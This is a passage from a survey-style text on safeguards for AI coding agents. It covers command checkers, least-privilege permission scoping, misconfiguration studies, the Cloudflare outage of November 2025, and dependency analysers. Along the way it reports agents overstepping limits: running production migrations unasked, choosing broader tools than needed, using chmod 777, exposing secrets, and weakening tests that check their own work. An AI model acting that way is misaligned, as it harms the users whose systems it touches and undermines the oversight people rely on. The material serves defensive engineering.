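A language model is slow and variable for a check that has to run before every command. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tried to do most of the work with fixed rules. Their checker first rewrites the command into a standard form without running it. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1, for the kind of action, the files it names, its resemblance to known dangerous patterns, and its structure. The total is a weighted sum:

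score(a) = w_1·kind(a) + w_2·path(a) + w_3·pattern(a) + w_4·structure(a)

The weights add up to 1. CARE allows a command that scores below a lower threshold and blocks one that reaches an upper threshold. If the score falls between the two, CARE blocks the command when there is strong evidence against it, such as a write to a protected file, and otherwise refers it to a language model.

The researchers tested CARE on 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. It stopped 75.9% of the dangerous commands and blocked three safe ones (0.9%), taking 2.3 milliseconds on average. Only 23 of the 549 commands reached the language model. Granite Guardian, a general safety model from IBM, stopped more of the dangerous commands (82.3%) but also blocked 45.9% of the safe ones. On a separate set of 300 harmless tasks, CARE blocked one command.

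Removing the path score from the rules-only version lowered F1, a measure that combines missed dangers and false blocks, from 85.0% to 68.0%. To compute the score, CARE distinguishes reading a system file from writing to it, and checks the system to see where any link named in the command leads. This check wouldn't reveal links deeper inside a folder, like the 614 junctions in the deleted mirror, because the command doesn't name them.

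Dangerous commands made up 40% of the test set but are far rarer in normal work. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, the same rates would give about 12 false blocks for every correct one. The dangerous commands also came mostly from collections of known attacks, where the threat is usually visible in the text. But `make clean` gets the same score whether the Makefile is harmless or destructive. Wu and colleagues found that CARE, like other approvers that work from text, let most such hidden harm through. Liu and colleagues present their checker as an addition to a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

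### Choosing the least access

With all of these mechanisms, someone still has to decide which permissions the agent needs. Companies have traditionally granted access by job role, because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that software can now work out the permissions for each task, because an agent's task arrives as text.

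*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can set an agent's permissions before it starts. Its benchmark, AuthBench, contains 120 realistic terminal tasks. Given a task and its environment, the model writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs check whether the agent can complete the task under the model's policy and whether an attack can succeed.

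Leading models often left out access that the task required and, in the same policy, granted access that was unnecessary or sensitive. Telling a model to be stricter would therefore fix one error and worsen the other. More reasoning didn't solve the problem either, because it only made each model more consistent in its tendency to grant too much or too little access.

Splitting the job in two worked better. The model first goes through the task step by step and lists everything it might need, then checks whether the task justifies each item. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested.

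To set a tight boundary in the first of those steps, the operator must predict what the work will use, though not what will go wrong. Hidden dependencies make this prediction difficult too. If the operator withholds something necessary, the task usually fails visibly, but excess access goes unnoticed until something misuses it. This is a good reason to start with tight permissions and add access when a command fails for lack of it.

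Offering a narrow tool isn't enough if the agent can still use a broad one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents frequently choose the more powerful tool when they don't need it. Additional training reduced this without hurting performance, but removing the broad tool prevents it regardless of how the agent was trained.

### The cost in blocked work

Tight limits also stop legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by running 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 terminal tasks, three times each, under three policies. The open policy gave the agent administrator rights, unrestricted network access and a writable file system. A second policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also limited network access to a list of approved domains and made most files outside the working folders read-only.

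Every combination succeeded less often and cost more under the strictest policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%. Seven of the tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbids.

On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% without administrator rights, and to 65.1% under the full set of limits. About three quarters of the drop therefore came from working as an ordinary user, which is how most developers already run an agent on their own machine. For them, the network and file limits might lower success by only a couple of percentage points. However, those limits raised costs well beyond the effect of losing administrator rights.

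The researchers did not tell the agents about the restrictions. The agents discovered them only when operations failed, and even then they rarely gave up. In the two tasks the researchers studied closely, nearly all the extra work was building a blocked tool from source or finding substitute data. An agent that knew the limits in advance might waste less effort.

The losses were also predictable. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy, the success rate hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%). On the 32 where the researchers had to write a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. An operator can make the same check by running the project's normal build and tests under the proposed limits before the agent starts. The study measured only the drop in success, so it doesn't show how much harm the limits prevent.

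### Access for a database migration

Suppose an agent has to add a delivery-date column to the `orders` table of an online shop, using the project's `make migrate`. A migration is a script that changes a database's structure. The task names the live database, which matters because Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that attempted migrations on a production database on its own initiative. A reasonable set of permissions would be:

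| Resource | Access during the migration | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | Read; write only to a folder for logs and temporary files | The existing script does something unexpected |
| Network | The database server only | A change in the database triggers actions elsewhere |
| Database account | Ownership of `orders`, no rights over other tables | Loss or corruption of `orders` |
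| Backup | None; another account creates and holds it | Restoring it loses orders placed since |

The database account's permissions can't be much narrower than this. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an ordinary account can add a column only to a table it owns, and an owner can also delete the table. PostgreSQL has no permission that only allows an account to add a particular column.

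In Wu and colleagues' example, `make migrate` also deleted three tables. The account would still have helped if the tables had been on a database server, which would refuse to let it delete tables that belong to someone else. But the test database was a single file, `app.db`, and permission to write to a file covers every table in it. In that case, the best protection permissions can offer is a backup the agent can't access.

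The operator should also disable the account when the migration ends. Otherwise, a harmless-looking test later in the session could change live orders. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes the risk of access outlasting the step it was granted for, and presents PORTICO, a monitor that grants such access when the agent reaches the step and revokes it afterwards.

Alternatively, the agent could write the migration script and leave a release system to run it with that system's own credential. The agent would then need write access to the source code but no database account, so each arrangement requires access that the other doesn't. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that a task can have several such minimal sets of access, and recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. For a live shop, the second arrangement is probably safer if someone reviews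 the script before its release, but without a review, a harmful script would still do the same damage later.

Either way, a person should review both the migration script and the command before approving the production run. Under the first arrangement, a correct script can still lock the `orders` table for several minutes and stop the shop from taking payments. If the output contains customers' addresses, the harness sends them to the model's provider, and restoring the backup won't undo the disclosure.

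## Where to look: the root causes found in misconfiguration studies

A person reviewing a migration before it reaches a live shop can't read every setting in the project, the database and the surrounding servers. Studies of misconfigured software help narrow the search. They collect cases in which someone changed a setting, the system accepted the change, and something broke that the person wasn't looking at. An agent that runs `make clean` with the wrong Makefile is in much the same position, because it gets no warning before the damage occurs.

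Misconfigurations account for a large share of software problems. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (Zhang, He et al., 2021) cites figures from Facebook, where engineers committed configuration changes thousands of times a day and misconfigurations contributed to 16% of production incidents.

### Legal values and distant settings

Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, made one of the first attempts to describe real misconfigurations systematically. They studied a random sample of 546 problems that users had reported and someone had resolved. Of these, 309 came from a commercial storage system with thousands of customers and 237 from four open-source systems: CentOS (an operating system), MySQL (a database), Apache (a web server) and OpenLDAP (a directory service).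 The results differ between the five systems, so the table gives the lowest and highest figures.

| Finding | Share across the five systems |
|---|---|
| Errors that were mistakes in setting a parameter | 70.0–85.5% |
| Parameter mistakes in which the value was legal | 46.3–61.9% |
| Parameter mistakes in which values were inconsistent with each other | 12.2–29.7% |
| Errors involving settings outside the examined system | 21.7–57.3% |
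| Errors for which the system's message identified the mistake | 7.2–15.5% |
| Errors that made the system fail without a message | 22.6–26.7% |

A parameter is a named value, such as a size limit. An illegal value breaks a rule that software can check, such as the storage system's requirement that one kind of name be in lower case. A legal value passes every such check but still has an unwanted effect. For example, `AutoCommit = True` slows down a MySQL database.

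Inconsistent values are harder to catch than other illegal ones. In one example from Yin and colleagues, PHP could keep up to 400 connections to MySQL open, while MySQL accepted only 300. Each number was valid in its own file. Checking each value on its own would miss both these inconsistencies and values that are legal but wrong, which together account for at least 58% of the parameter mistakes in every system. An agent that edits a setting and sees the program restart normally therefore has only weak evidence that the edit was safe.

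Some of the outside settings were on different hosts. An operator who applies least privilege by limiting an agent to the project folder may also prevent it from reading the settings that determine what its commands will do. Read access to the configuration of neighboring systems is often worth granting, with the secrets removed, even when write access isn't.

Even when a configuration value was illegal, the message identified the mistake in only 4.3% to 26.9% of cases. Misleading messages also did harm by sending people to look in the wrong place. Poor messages matter more for an agent than for a person, because an agent sees little besides the text its commands return.

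Most of the errors occurred when someone used a function for the first time. In the two most complex systems, however, between 16.7% and 32.4% occurred in something that used to work, which is closer to an agent changing a running project. The sample covers only server software and only problems users reported, so it leaves out problems they fixed themselves or never noticed.

### Four root causes in 772 issues

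Knowing that a value was legal doesn't explain why it caused trouble. In *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sorted more recent cases by root cause. They started with 168,054 issues from question-and-answer sites, GitHub, mailing lists and official forums, and used keyword searches to narrow these to 2,313. They then read each one and kept the 772 in which a configuration change had solved the problem and the asker had accepted the answer. Most of these concern MySQL, PHP, Apache, the web server Nginx, PostgreSQL or Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets.

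Constraint violations, in which settings break a rule set by the software's developers, account for 171 issues (22%). Many are typing errors, but others break a rule that links two settings. One user's data import failed because MySQL's `read_buffer_size` was larger than its `max_allowed_packet`. Other users put a setting where it had no effect. An Apache user edited the main configuration file without knowing that a second file overrode it. Programs also differ in how they treat the same mistake. When the `try_files` option appears twice, Nginx drops one of the values without a warning, whereas duplicate settings stopped Hadoop with a fatal error.

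In 272 issues (35%), the configuration named a file, port or other resource that was unavailable to the program. The resource didn't exist in 178 of these issues, and a firewall, file permission or similar protection blocked access in another 70. In the rest, another program was already using the resource or the hardware couldn't meet the demand.

Component integration errors caused 100 issues (13%). A component was missing, or its version didn't match the rest of the system. Of the 58 version mismatches, 33 followed an upgrade.

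The remaining cause, misreading what a setting means, accounts for 259 issues (34%). One user tried to turn off network connections to MySQL by disabling the lines that specified its port and address, but MySQL fell back on its defaults. The option that turns off networking is `skip-networking`. Another user raised PHP's limit on file uploads, but Nginx had its own, lower limit. In 112 of these issues, the system didn't do what the user expected but showed no obvious symptom such as a crash.

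The four counts add up to 802 rather than 772, so some issues may have more than one cause, and the percentages are best treated as approximate.

Unavailable resources are the most frequent root cause, but misread settings are probably more dangerous. A program that can't find its file usually stops and reports an error, which an agent can then fix. But a program with a misread setting keeps running and does something valid that nobody wanted, which is much closer to a hidden side effect.

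Resources and components together account for 48% of the issues, within the range Yin and colleagues found for settings outside the examined system. The categories aren't identical, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, both studies suggest the cause often lies outside the file someone is editing.

There doesn't seem to be a general checker that an agent could run for all this. Liu and colleagues also reviewed 60 papers on detecting and diagnosing misconfigurations, published between 2003 and 2024. Only 11 had a publicly available tool, and only four of those tools had been updated in the past three years. Nine worked mainly with the programs their makers had tested them on, in some cases because the makers had hard-coded the option names. Some need a long-outdated version of Java. The researchers had wanted to compare how well the tools work, but too few were available for a fair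 test. Their review left out tools that only extract dependencies between settings, which are a separate line of work.

### Questions to ask before a change

The causes are easier to reuse than the tools, because each suggests something an agent can check before it acts. The last row of the table comes from the finding about settings outside the examined system.

| Cause | Question | Example of a check |
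|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Does the program use this copy of the setting, and which other values must agree with it? | Print the complete configuration (`nginx -T` does this for Nginx) and compare related limits |
| Unavailable resource | Does each path, port and account lead where its name suggests? | Follow links, and check sizes and owners |
| Component integration error | Which versions will run together? | Query the installed versions, not the ones the project asks for |
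| Misread meaning | What does this option or command do here, and what happens without it? | Read its definition and its default |
| Settings outside the system | What else reads the thing this change will alter? | Search other projects for the name of the file, table or setting |

Asking where each path leads would have exposed the Windows junctions and iCloud placeholders described earlier, and asking what `--show-diffs` does would have helped the user who ran it.

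Agents can't go through the whole list before every command, and for most commands doing so would be wasted effort. The questions are worth asking when a command deletes something, changes a setting or affects a system that other people use.

Settings are worth checking even when the software reports no errors. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,178 configuration-related changes that developers made to four large cloud systems over two and a half years. Developers had added most of the code that checks settings only after a bad value caused a failure or slowed down a system in production. More than half of these late checks were basic, such as whether a value was empty or within range. A program may therefore accept a bad value only because it hasn't yet caused anyone a problem. Some wrong settings also do no harm until the system first uses them.

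### The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025

One large outage started with a change that was correct in itself. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, published a detailed account the same day.

Cloudflare scores each request to a website for how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model needs a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it uses. A database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to every machine in its network because bots change their tactics quickly.

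At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. Its users could already access a set of underlying tables, but those tables didn't appear when a user listed what was available. The change made this access explicit so that Cloudflare could apply limits to individual users. The tables now appeared in the list, as the engineers intended.

The query that generated the feature file selected the columns of a table called `http_requests_features` without naming a database. This made no difference while only one database was visible. Once a second database became visible, the query also returned the columns of the underlying table there, and the file filled with duplicates.

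The program that handles traffic had set aside memory for up to 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit must have seemed generous, but the new file exceeded it. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, though getting from about 60 features to more than 200 takes more than a threefold increase.)

The newer version of the program didn't handle the error and crashed, so visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors.

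The permission change was spreading gradually through the database system, which made the fault harder to find, although a gradual rollout is normally a sensible precaution. Only the updated parts of the database produced a bad file, so every five minutes the network could receive a good file or a bad one, and it kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down as well. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the team first investigated a storage service that was returning errors. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger, and at 14:30 most traffic was flowing again. The last services recovered at 17:06.

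All the settings were valid. The person who wrote the query had wrongly assumed that the database would list only one set of columns, and the file's length had to stay within a limit in another program. Even a thorough check of the permission change would only have confirmed that it was correct. It would have been more useful to check what else read the list of tables that the change was about to alter.

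A search would have found a query with no database name. Running that query on a test copy before and after the change would have shown unexpected duplicates. They were reason enough to stop and investigate, even without predicting the outage, which would have required following the file into another program and finding the limit of 200.

Learning what caused one outage doesn't necessarily prevent the next. On December 5, another configuration change spread through Cloudflare's network almost instantly and disrupted about 28% of the applications behind it for 25 minutes, InfoQ (2026) reported. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished reworking how it makes such changes. The new process includes two safeguards that work without anyone knowing in advance what will go wrong. Most changes now go out in stages, with automatic reversal if monitoring detects a problem, and a program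 that can't read a new file keeps using the old one.

### Agents compared with human operators

Misconfiguration studies start with a setting that needed to change, but in many accidents with agents, the settings were fine. The Windows junctions, for example, worked as intended. So the studies are a good guide to where the decisive facts are, but their percentages don't predict how often an agent will run into each kind.

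Agents can search more text for those facts than a person typically would. A person setting up PHP may never open MySQL's configuration, but an agent can search both, along with the manuals, in seconds. However, it can only read what someone has written down, and according to Liu and colleagues, manuals often omit the rules that link one setting to another. Zhang and colleagues found that when developers improved their documentation, they commonly added missing rules and dependencies of this kind.

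An operator who has looked after a system for years also knows things that no file contains, such as which server is really in production or what broke the last time someone raised a limit. An agent normally starts without this knowledge. Cloudflare is trying to write some of it down by turning practices that only senior engineers knew into short rules. One rule requires every service to check that the systems it depends on are in an expected state. AI reviewers compare all of the company's code with the rules and request an extra manual review when code doesn't follow them.

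Cloudflare believes these rules would have stopped both outages, but it wrote the relevant ones with the outages in mind. Rules like these may also work better when a separate reviewer applies them than when they are in the agent's own prompt, where they made little difference in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*.

In *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025) tested agents that write configuration themselves. They gave 93 setup tasks, such as configuring a database or installing a project's dependencies, to agents in the OpenHands harness. The agents ran on five models, from GPT-4o to Claude 4 Sonnet, which have all since been replaced by newer ones. A detector built on GPT-4o searched more than 12,000 steps for insecure actions and found at least one in 21% of the runs.

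Most of the insecure actions exposed secrets, for example by writing a password into a script. Agents also used `chmod 777`, which lets every user on a machine read, change and run a file, ran downloaded scripts without checking them, and turned off security checks. Anyone who knows these commands can see what they do, so they aren't hidden side effects. They resemble the legal values in the older studies, because the system accepts them and the work continues. They can also make a hidden effect possible later, since after `chmod 777` any user or program on the machine can replace the contents of a script that the agent will routinely run.

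Claude 4 Sonnet took an insecure action in 27% of its runs, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. Their rates per step were almost identical, at 1.9%, but Claude took more than twice as many steps, which gave it more opportunities to do something insecure. Agents that work faster and longer than people also have more of these opportunities, even if each action is no riskier.

The 21% is probably too low. In a sample of 500 hand-labeled steps, the detector found only 11 of the 18 insecure ones, even though the researchers had tuned it on that sample. Most of the actions it missed could be acceptable in a test environment but not in production. Judging them requires facts about the environment that an agent has to look up.

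When Kozak and colleagues explained to the agent what was wrong, it corrected 70% of the insecure actions on average. GPT-4.1 corrected 95% and Claude 4 Sonnet 55%. In many cases, the model could find a safer method but hadn't checked whether it needed one. Asking it the right question at the right moment might help for the same reason, although a security reminder just before the risky step did slightly worse, at 65%.

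An agent's lack of local memory matters less if someone who has that memory reviews its changes. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examines how often this happens. It analyzes 26,999 accepted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project, from June and July 2025. All came from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The study looks for pull requests that changed an application together with the files used to build, test or deploy it.

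Only about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests did both. Depending on the dataset, between 43.1% and 56.2% of those were merged without outside review, typically within about half an hour. This happened even when agents couldn't approve their own changes. Among contributors without write access, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower for agents than for people.

Accepting these combined changes without reading them is risky, because an agent that edits both a program and its automated tests can weaken the tests that should catch its own mistakes. For reviewed changes of this kind, the median delay was 13 hours longer in the larger dataset than for similar changes that touched only the application, and the whole process took about three times as long. Most of the extra time came from the files that control automated testing and server setup.

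The study counted reviews rather than failures, so it doesn't show that the unreviewed changes broke anything. A developer may also have read an agent's work before submitting it. The larger dataset was missing the file lists for 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, so the results mostly describe other agents.

Soualhi and Suleiman recommend strict access controls for the parts of a project that contain deployment files. On GitHub, for instance, a project can require a named owner to approve any change to particular files. If that owner runs the system, at least one reviewer may know why a limit is set to 200.

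## Reading the dependencies before a change

Static analysis means working out what a program can do by examining its code and settings without running it. Before a change, an agent can use it to find what else depends on the thing it is about to alter. For example, if the agent can find the code that enforces a limit of 200, nobody has to remember why the limit is 200.

Sometimes this takes one command. `make -n clean` prints the commands that `make clean` would run, so in the destructive workspace described at the start, it would show that `make clean` deletes `src/` and `.git/`. However, a Makefile can contain commands that Make runs even in this mode, and for `make migrate` the preview might show only the name of a script, which the agent would then have to read. Settings are harder to trace because the code that uses a setting may be far from the file that contains it, or in a different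 program.

### From a setting to the code that uses it

Xu, Zhang and colleagues built SPEX, a tool that extracts rules about settings from source code (*Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations*, 2013). SPEX first maps each setting to the variable that holds its value. Most programs do this mapping in a uniform way, so SPEX needs few instructions from developers. PostgreSQL, for example, lists each setting's name with its variable, and three lines of instructions were enough to map 82 settings.

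SPEX then follows each variable through the program, including across function calls, and infers the setting's constraints from how the program uses its value. If the program opens the value as a file, the setting must be a file path. If the program compares the value with fixed numbers, those numbers give the permitted range. For instance, OpenLDAP keeps `index_intlen` between 4 and 255, and silently changes 300 to 255.

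The last step is to look for other settings in the same conditions. In a control dependency, one setting determines whether another has any effect. SPEX records this as

(P, V, ⋄) ↦ Q

where ⋄ is a comparison such as = or >. It means that the program uses setting Q only when P ⋄ V is true. In PostgreSQL, the code that uses `commit_siblings` runs only if `fsync` is not zero, which gives (`fsync`, 0, ≠) ↦ `commit_siblings`. When the program compares two settings with each other, SPEX records how their values must relate. In MySQL, for example, `ft_max_word_len` must be greater than `ft_min_word_len`.

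A condition that guards one use of a setting may not guard the others. The file server vsftpd uses `listen_port` after checking either `listen` or `listen_ipv6`, so neither setting is required on its own. SPEX therefore scores each control dependency, roughly by the share of uses that the condition guards, and reports only those above 0.75. The dependencies on `listen` and `listen_ipv6` each score 0.5, so SPEX drops both and misses the rule that the port has no effect unless one of the two settings is on.

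### Two timeouts that must stay in order

Suppose an online shop calls a separate payment service. The shop waits 30 seconds for an answer, and the payment service gives up on a bank after 20. The shop's code contains these lines:

```
wait = config.get_int("shop.checkout_timeout")    # 30 seconds
limit = config.get_int("payments.timeout")        # 20 seconds

can_retry = limit < wait

if can_retry:
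    retry_failed_payment(order)
```

A user complains that payments through a slow bank keep failing, and the agent proposes raising `payments.timeout` to 45. The value is valid, and both services would restart without an error.

An analyzer would map the two settings to `limit` and `wait`, follow both into `can_retry`, and find that `retry_failed_payment` runs only when `can_retry` is true. The inferred constraint is `payments.timeout` < `shop.checkout_timeout`. The agent could then get a warning like this before it saves the edit:

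```
payments.timeout: 20 -> 45
Rule: payments.timeout < shop.checkout_timeout (now 30)
If broken: retry_failed_payment never runs; no error message
Source: shop/checkout.py, line 4
```

The shop would now time out while the payment service was still trying to charge the card, so a customer could see a failure message and still be charged. This is worse than the effect described in the warning, and the agent has to work it out from what the timeouts mean because nothing in these lines describes it. Raising `shop.checkout_timeout` to 60 would satisfy the rule, but the agent should then check what depends on that setting too.

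This example is easy because one program reads both values and compares them. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding and Discovering Software Configuration Dependencies in Cloud and Datacenter Systems* (2020), describe a harder one that caused real trouble. HBase is a database that stores its files in HDFS, a file system spread over many machines. When HBase recovers files after a failure, its timeout must be at least as long as three other delays combined:

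`hbase.lease.recovery.dfs.timeout` ≥ `hbase.lease.recovery.pause` + `dfs.client.socket-timeout` + `dfs.heartbeat.interval`

If the timeout is too short, the recovery loops forever. Neither program checks that the timeout is long enough, so a tool that looks for comparisons in the code would probably miss this requirement.

### How much the analyzers find

Xu and colleagues ran SPEX on a commercial storage system and six open-source servers. SPEX inferred about 3,800 constraints for more than 2,500 settings, but only 300 link one setting to another. The other 3,500 each give the type or range of a single setting.

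The researchers deliberately broke the inferred rules to see how the programs react to mistakes. This exposed 743 weaknesses. The program crashed or hung in only 26 of them. In 599, it silently changed or ignored the setting, so an agent would have seen a normal start with no warning or error.

SPEX's constraints were more than 90% accurate in most cases, but the rules that link settings were less reliable. Accuracy ranged from 64% in vsftpd to 100% in Apache for control dependencies, and from 50% to 100% for relations between values. SPEX could have helped avoid an estimated 24% to 38% of the past problems examined from users of four of the systems. Many of the rest involved settings in more than one program, which SPEX can't connect.

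Chen and colleagues also looked for those connections. They searched the documentation of 16 data center systems, checked each candidate against the code, and found 521 dependencies, 97 of them between different programs. They then built cDep, a tool that gives each setting a "color" and passes that color to every variable that receives the setting's value. Where two colors meet in a known pattern, cDep reports a dependency. The last column covers the eight Java and Scala systems they tested cDep on.

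| Type | Meaning | Share of the 521 | Known cases found by cDep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | One setting determines whether another has any effect | 50% | 143 of 145 |
| Value relationship | The values must fit together, such as a minimum and a maximum | 31% | 80 of 100 |
| Default value | An empty setting takes its value from another | 11% | 38 of 38 |
| Behavioral | Several settings feed one operation, such as a host and a port | 4% | 11 of 14 |
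| Overwrite | One setting replaces another's value | 3% | 3 of 16 |

Overall, cDep found 87.9% of the known dependencies and 448 others, 423 of which were not in the documentation. Only 6.0% of its reports were false alarms. It did worst on overwrites, which are rare but especially confusing because an agent can edit a setting correctly and another program can then replace its value.

The study also shows why an agent shouldn't rely on the software to report a bad combination of values. OpenStack, a system for running clouds, had no code to check 29% of the value relationships and checked another 40% only after startup. The Hadoop-based systems often corrected a bad combination themselves, but they gave no message in 32 of 40 such cases.

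These analyzers mostly look for wrong or ineffective settings. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020) addresses valid settings that make a system unexpectedly slow. It detects them with symbolic execution, which explores the different paths a program could take.

### Edits that have no effect

An agent can also report success when its change has had no effect. Suppose a user asks it to block one address from a website, and it adds `Deny from 192.168.30.1` to Apache's configuration. If the file already contains `Order Deny,Allow` and `Allow from all`, the allow rule overrides the denial, and the address can still reach the site.

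In *Static Detection of Silent Misconfigurations with Deep Interaction Analysis*, Zhang, Piskac and colleagues (2021) call such a setting a silent misconfiguration. Their tool, ConfigX, finds the blocks of code that run only when a setting has a particular value. If one setting switches off the block that uses another, or replaces what that block produced, ConfigX derives a rule. It discards the rule if a logic solver proves that the two pieces of code can never run together. Before checking a user's file, ConfigX fills in the default values, because the setting that causes the problem is often missing from the file. For example, Apache ignores every `RewriteRule` until someone adds `RewriteEngine On`.

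ConfigX derived 151 rules for Apache, vsftpd and PostgreSQL, and used them to find 2,233 silent misconfigurations in 457 files. Deriving the rules took up to 52 minutes per program, but checking a file takes almost no time. An operator could therefore prepare the rules in advance and let the agent consult them before each edit.

The researchers report no false alarms, but one of their examples looks like a false alarm. They conclude that vsftpd's `connect_from_port_20` overwrites the effect of `chown_uploads`, but the code they print uses `|=`, which adds a permission and keeps the earlier ones. ConfigX also derives its rules one function at a time, so a setting that has no effect in one function may still matter in another. Since vsftpd accounts for 1,005 of the findings, the total could be very inaccurate.

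Replies from users are better evidence, though there were few. The team sent 160 randomly chosen findings and got 19 responses, 16 of which confirmed the problem. These misconfigurations had lasted more than two years on average.

### Learning from other installations

EnCore looks for relations that many installations share, instead of tracing code. It also considers the environment, such as which files exist and who owns them. This lets it learn, for example, that MySQL's data folder should belong to the account that runs MySQL, which nobody could check from the configuration file alone.

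Chen and colleagues explain the general method. Someone supplies a template, such as "A is larger than B", and the tool tests it on many configuration files. A simple measure of how well a relation holds is

confidence(A > B) = installations in which A > B / installations that have both settings

If the shop's software ran at 100 companies and 97 of them kept the payment timeout below the checkout timeout, the relation would have a confidence of 0.97. The tool could then flag the value of 45 even if no code compared the two settings.

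The dissertation *Software Configuration Learning and Recommendation* reports that the tool EnCore, which it describes, found 37 new misconfigurations in 25 public images (ready-made copies of a whole system) on Amazon's cloud. EnCore found 24 more in 22 images from a company's private cloud.

But the software doesn't always require what most installations do. If nearly everyone keeps the defaults, any relation between two defaults will look like a rule. *ConfEx* (2020) points out that a checker also has to determine which configuration files are in use, because inactive ones cause false alarms. And a company's own software may run in only one place, which leaves no other installation to compare it with.

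Looking for values that have to match can still help within a single project. *CfgNet* (Simon, Ruckel and Siegmund, 2023) tracks such settings across a project's containers, build tools and automated test pipelines. If an agent changes the port in an application's settings, a tool like this can point to the container file that still contains the old number.

### Plans from infrastructure tools

Many companies describe their servers, networks and databases in files, and a tool such as Terraform makes the real systems match. The command `terraform plan` compares the files with what exists and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete, without making the changes. The list can show that a small edit would have a serious effect. For example, changing the disk image of an Amazon server makes Terraform delete the server and build a new one, which the plan marks as a replacement.

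A Terraform plan covers only declared changes to resources that Terraform manages. If someone created a server by hand and it relies on a network rule that the agent is deleting, the plan shows the deletion but not the server that will lose its connection. The plan also doesn't list everything a cloud service does automatically. For example, deleting a database in Amazon RDS also deletes the database's automatic backups by default, but the plan doesn't list each backup.

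Some values in the plan appear only as "known after apply", because the cloud provider hasn't assigned them yet. If the change runs a setup script, the plan doesn't show what the script will do. The real systems can also change before the plan is applied.

Running `terraform plan` can also have side effects, because a project can tell Terraform to run an outside program to look up a value while it prepares the plan. A permission rule that treats `terraform plan` as read-only can therefore let an agent run arbitrary code.

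An operator can still block the agent from applying any saved plan that deletes or replaces something. This wouldn't have stopped Cloudflare's permission change, which deleted nothing, so someone also has to search for whatever uses each item the plan lists.

### Dependency maps for agents

Several recent projects give agents a map of dependencies. *Blast Radius* (2026) defines an edit's reach as every file or symbol within k steps of it in the project's dependency graph:

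R_k(S_0) = {v : d(S_0, v) ≤ k}

Here S_0 is what the agent edited and d is the number of steps along the shortest path. The same system prompts for a checkpoint when the accumulated changes to a file exceed a threshold. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an agent that uses impact analysis during review. The agent would flag a small change to a default timeout as high-impact if many parts of the system depend on that timeout.

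*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested whether a coding agent does less damage when it has a map of which tests cover which source files. The paper's tool analyzes a Python project and writes this map to a text file. The agent looks up the files it has changed, runs the listed tests and fixes what it broke. Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, attempted 100 real GitHub issues under three conditions. In one, the agent had only instructions to write tests before code.

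| | Ordinary prompt | Instructions only | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Previously passing tests that broke | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Nearly all of the map's apparent 70% reduction in damage comes from two tasks. With the ordinary prompt, the agent's patches for these tasks caused 402 of the 562 broken tests. With the map, it broke 12 tests in one of them and submitted no patch for the other. Without those two tasks, the rates are 1.8% with the ordinary prompt and 1.7% with the map. The harm from instructions alone is just as concentrated, with four patches accounting for 683 of the 799 broken tests.

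So the map may prevent an occasional disaster, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes ordinary patches safer. Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents benefit more from knowing which tests to check than from being told how to work. Katz (2024) similarly argues that human administrators usually make configuration mistakes because they don't know enough about how settings interact. The idea is plausible, but it needs a larger test that uses stronger models and covers settings as well as code.

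Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, studied damage to running services. Their system, GuardedAct, checks repairs that a language model proposes after a failure. It follows a graph of which services depend on which, simulates the repair, and estimates the harm to every service within three steps of the target:

B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a)

For each service s, w(s) is its weight by traffic and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated period in which action a would make it much slower or more error-prone. GuardedAct then combines B with a score r, between 0 and 1, for how easily someone can reverse that kind of action:

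RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) · (1 − r(a))

B_max is the largest B among the repairs proposed for the incident. If RC is at least 0.6, the repair runs automatically. Otherwise, a person reviews it.

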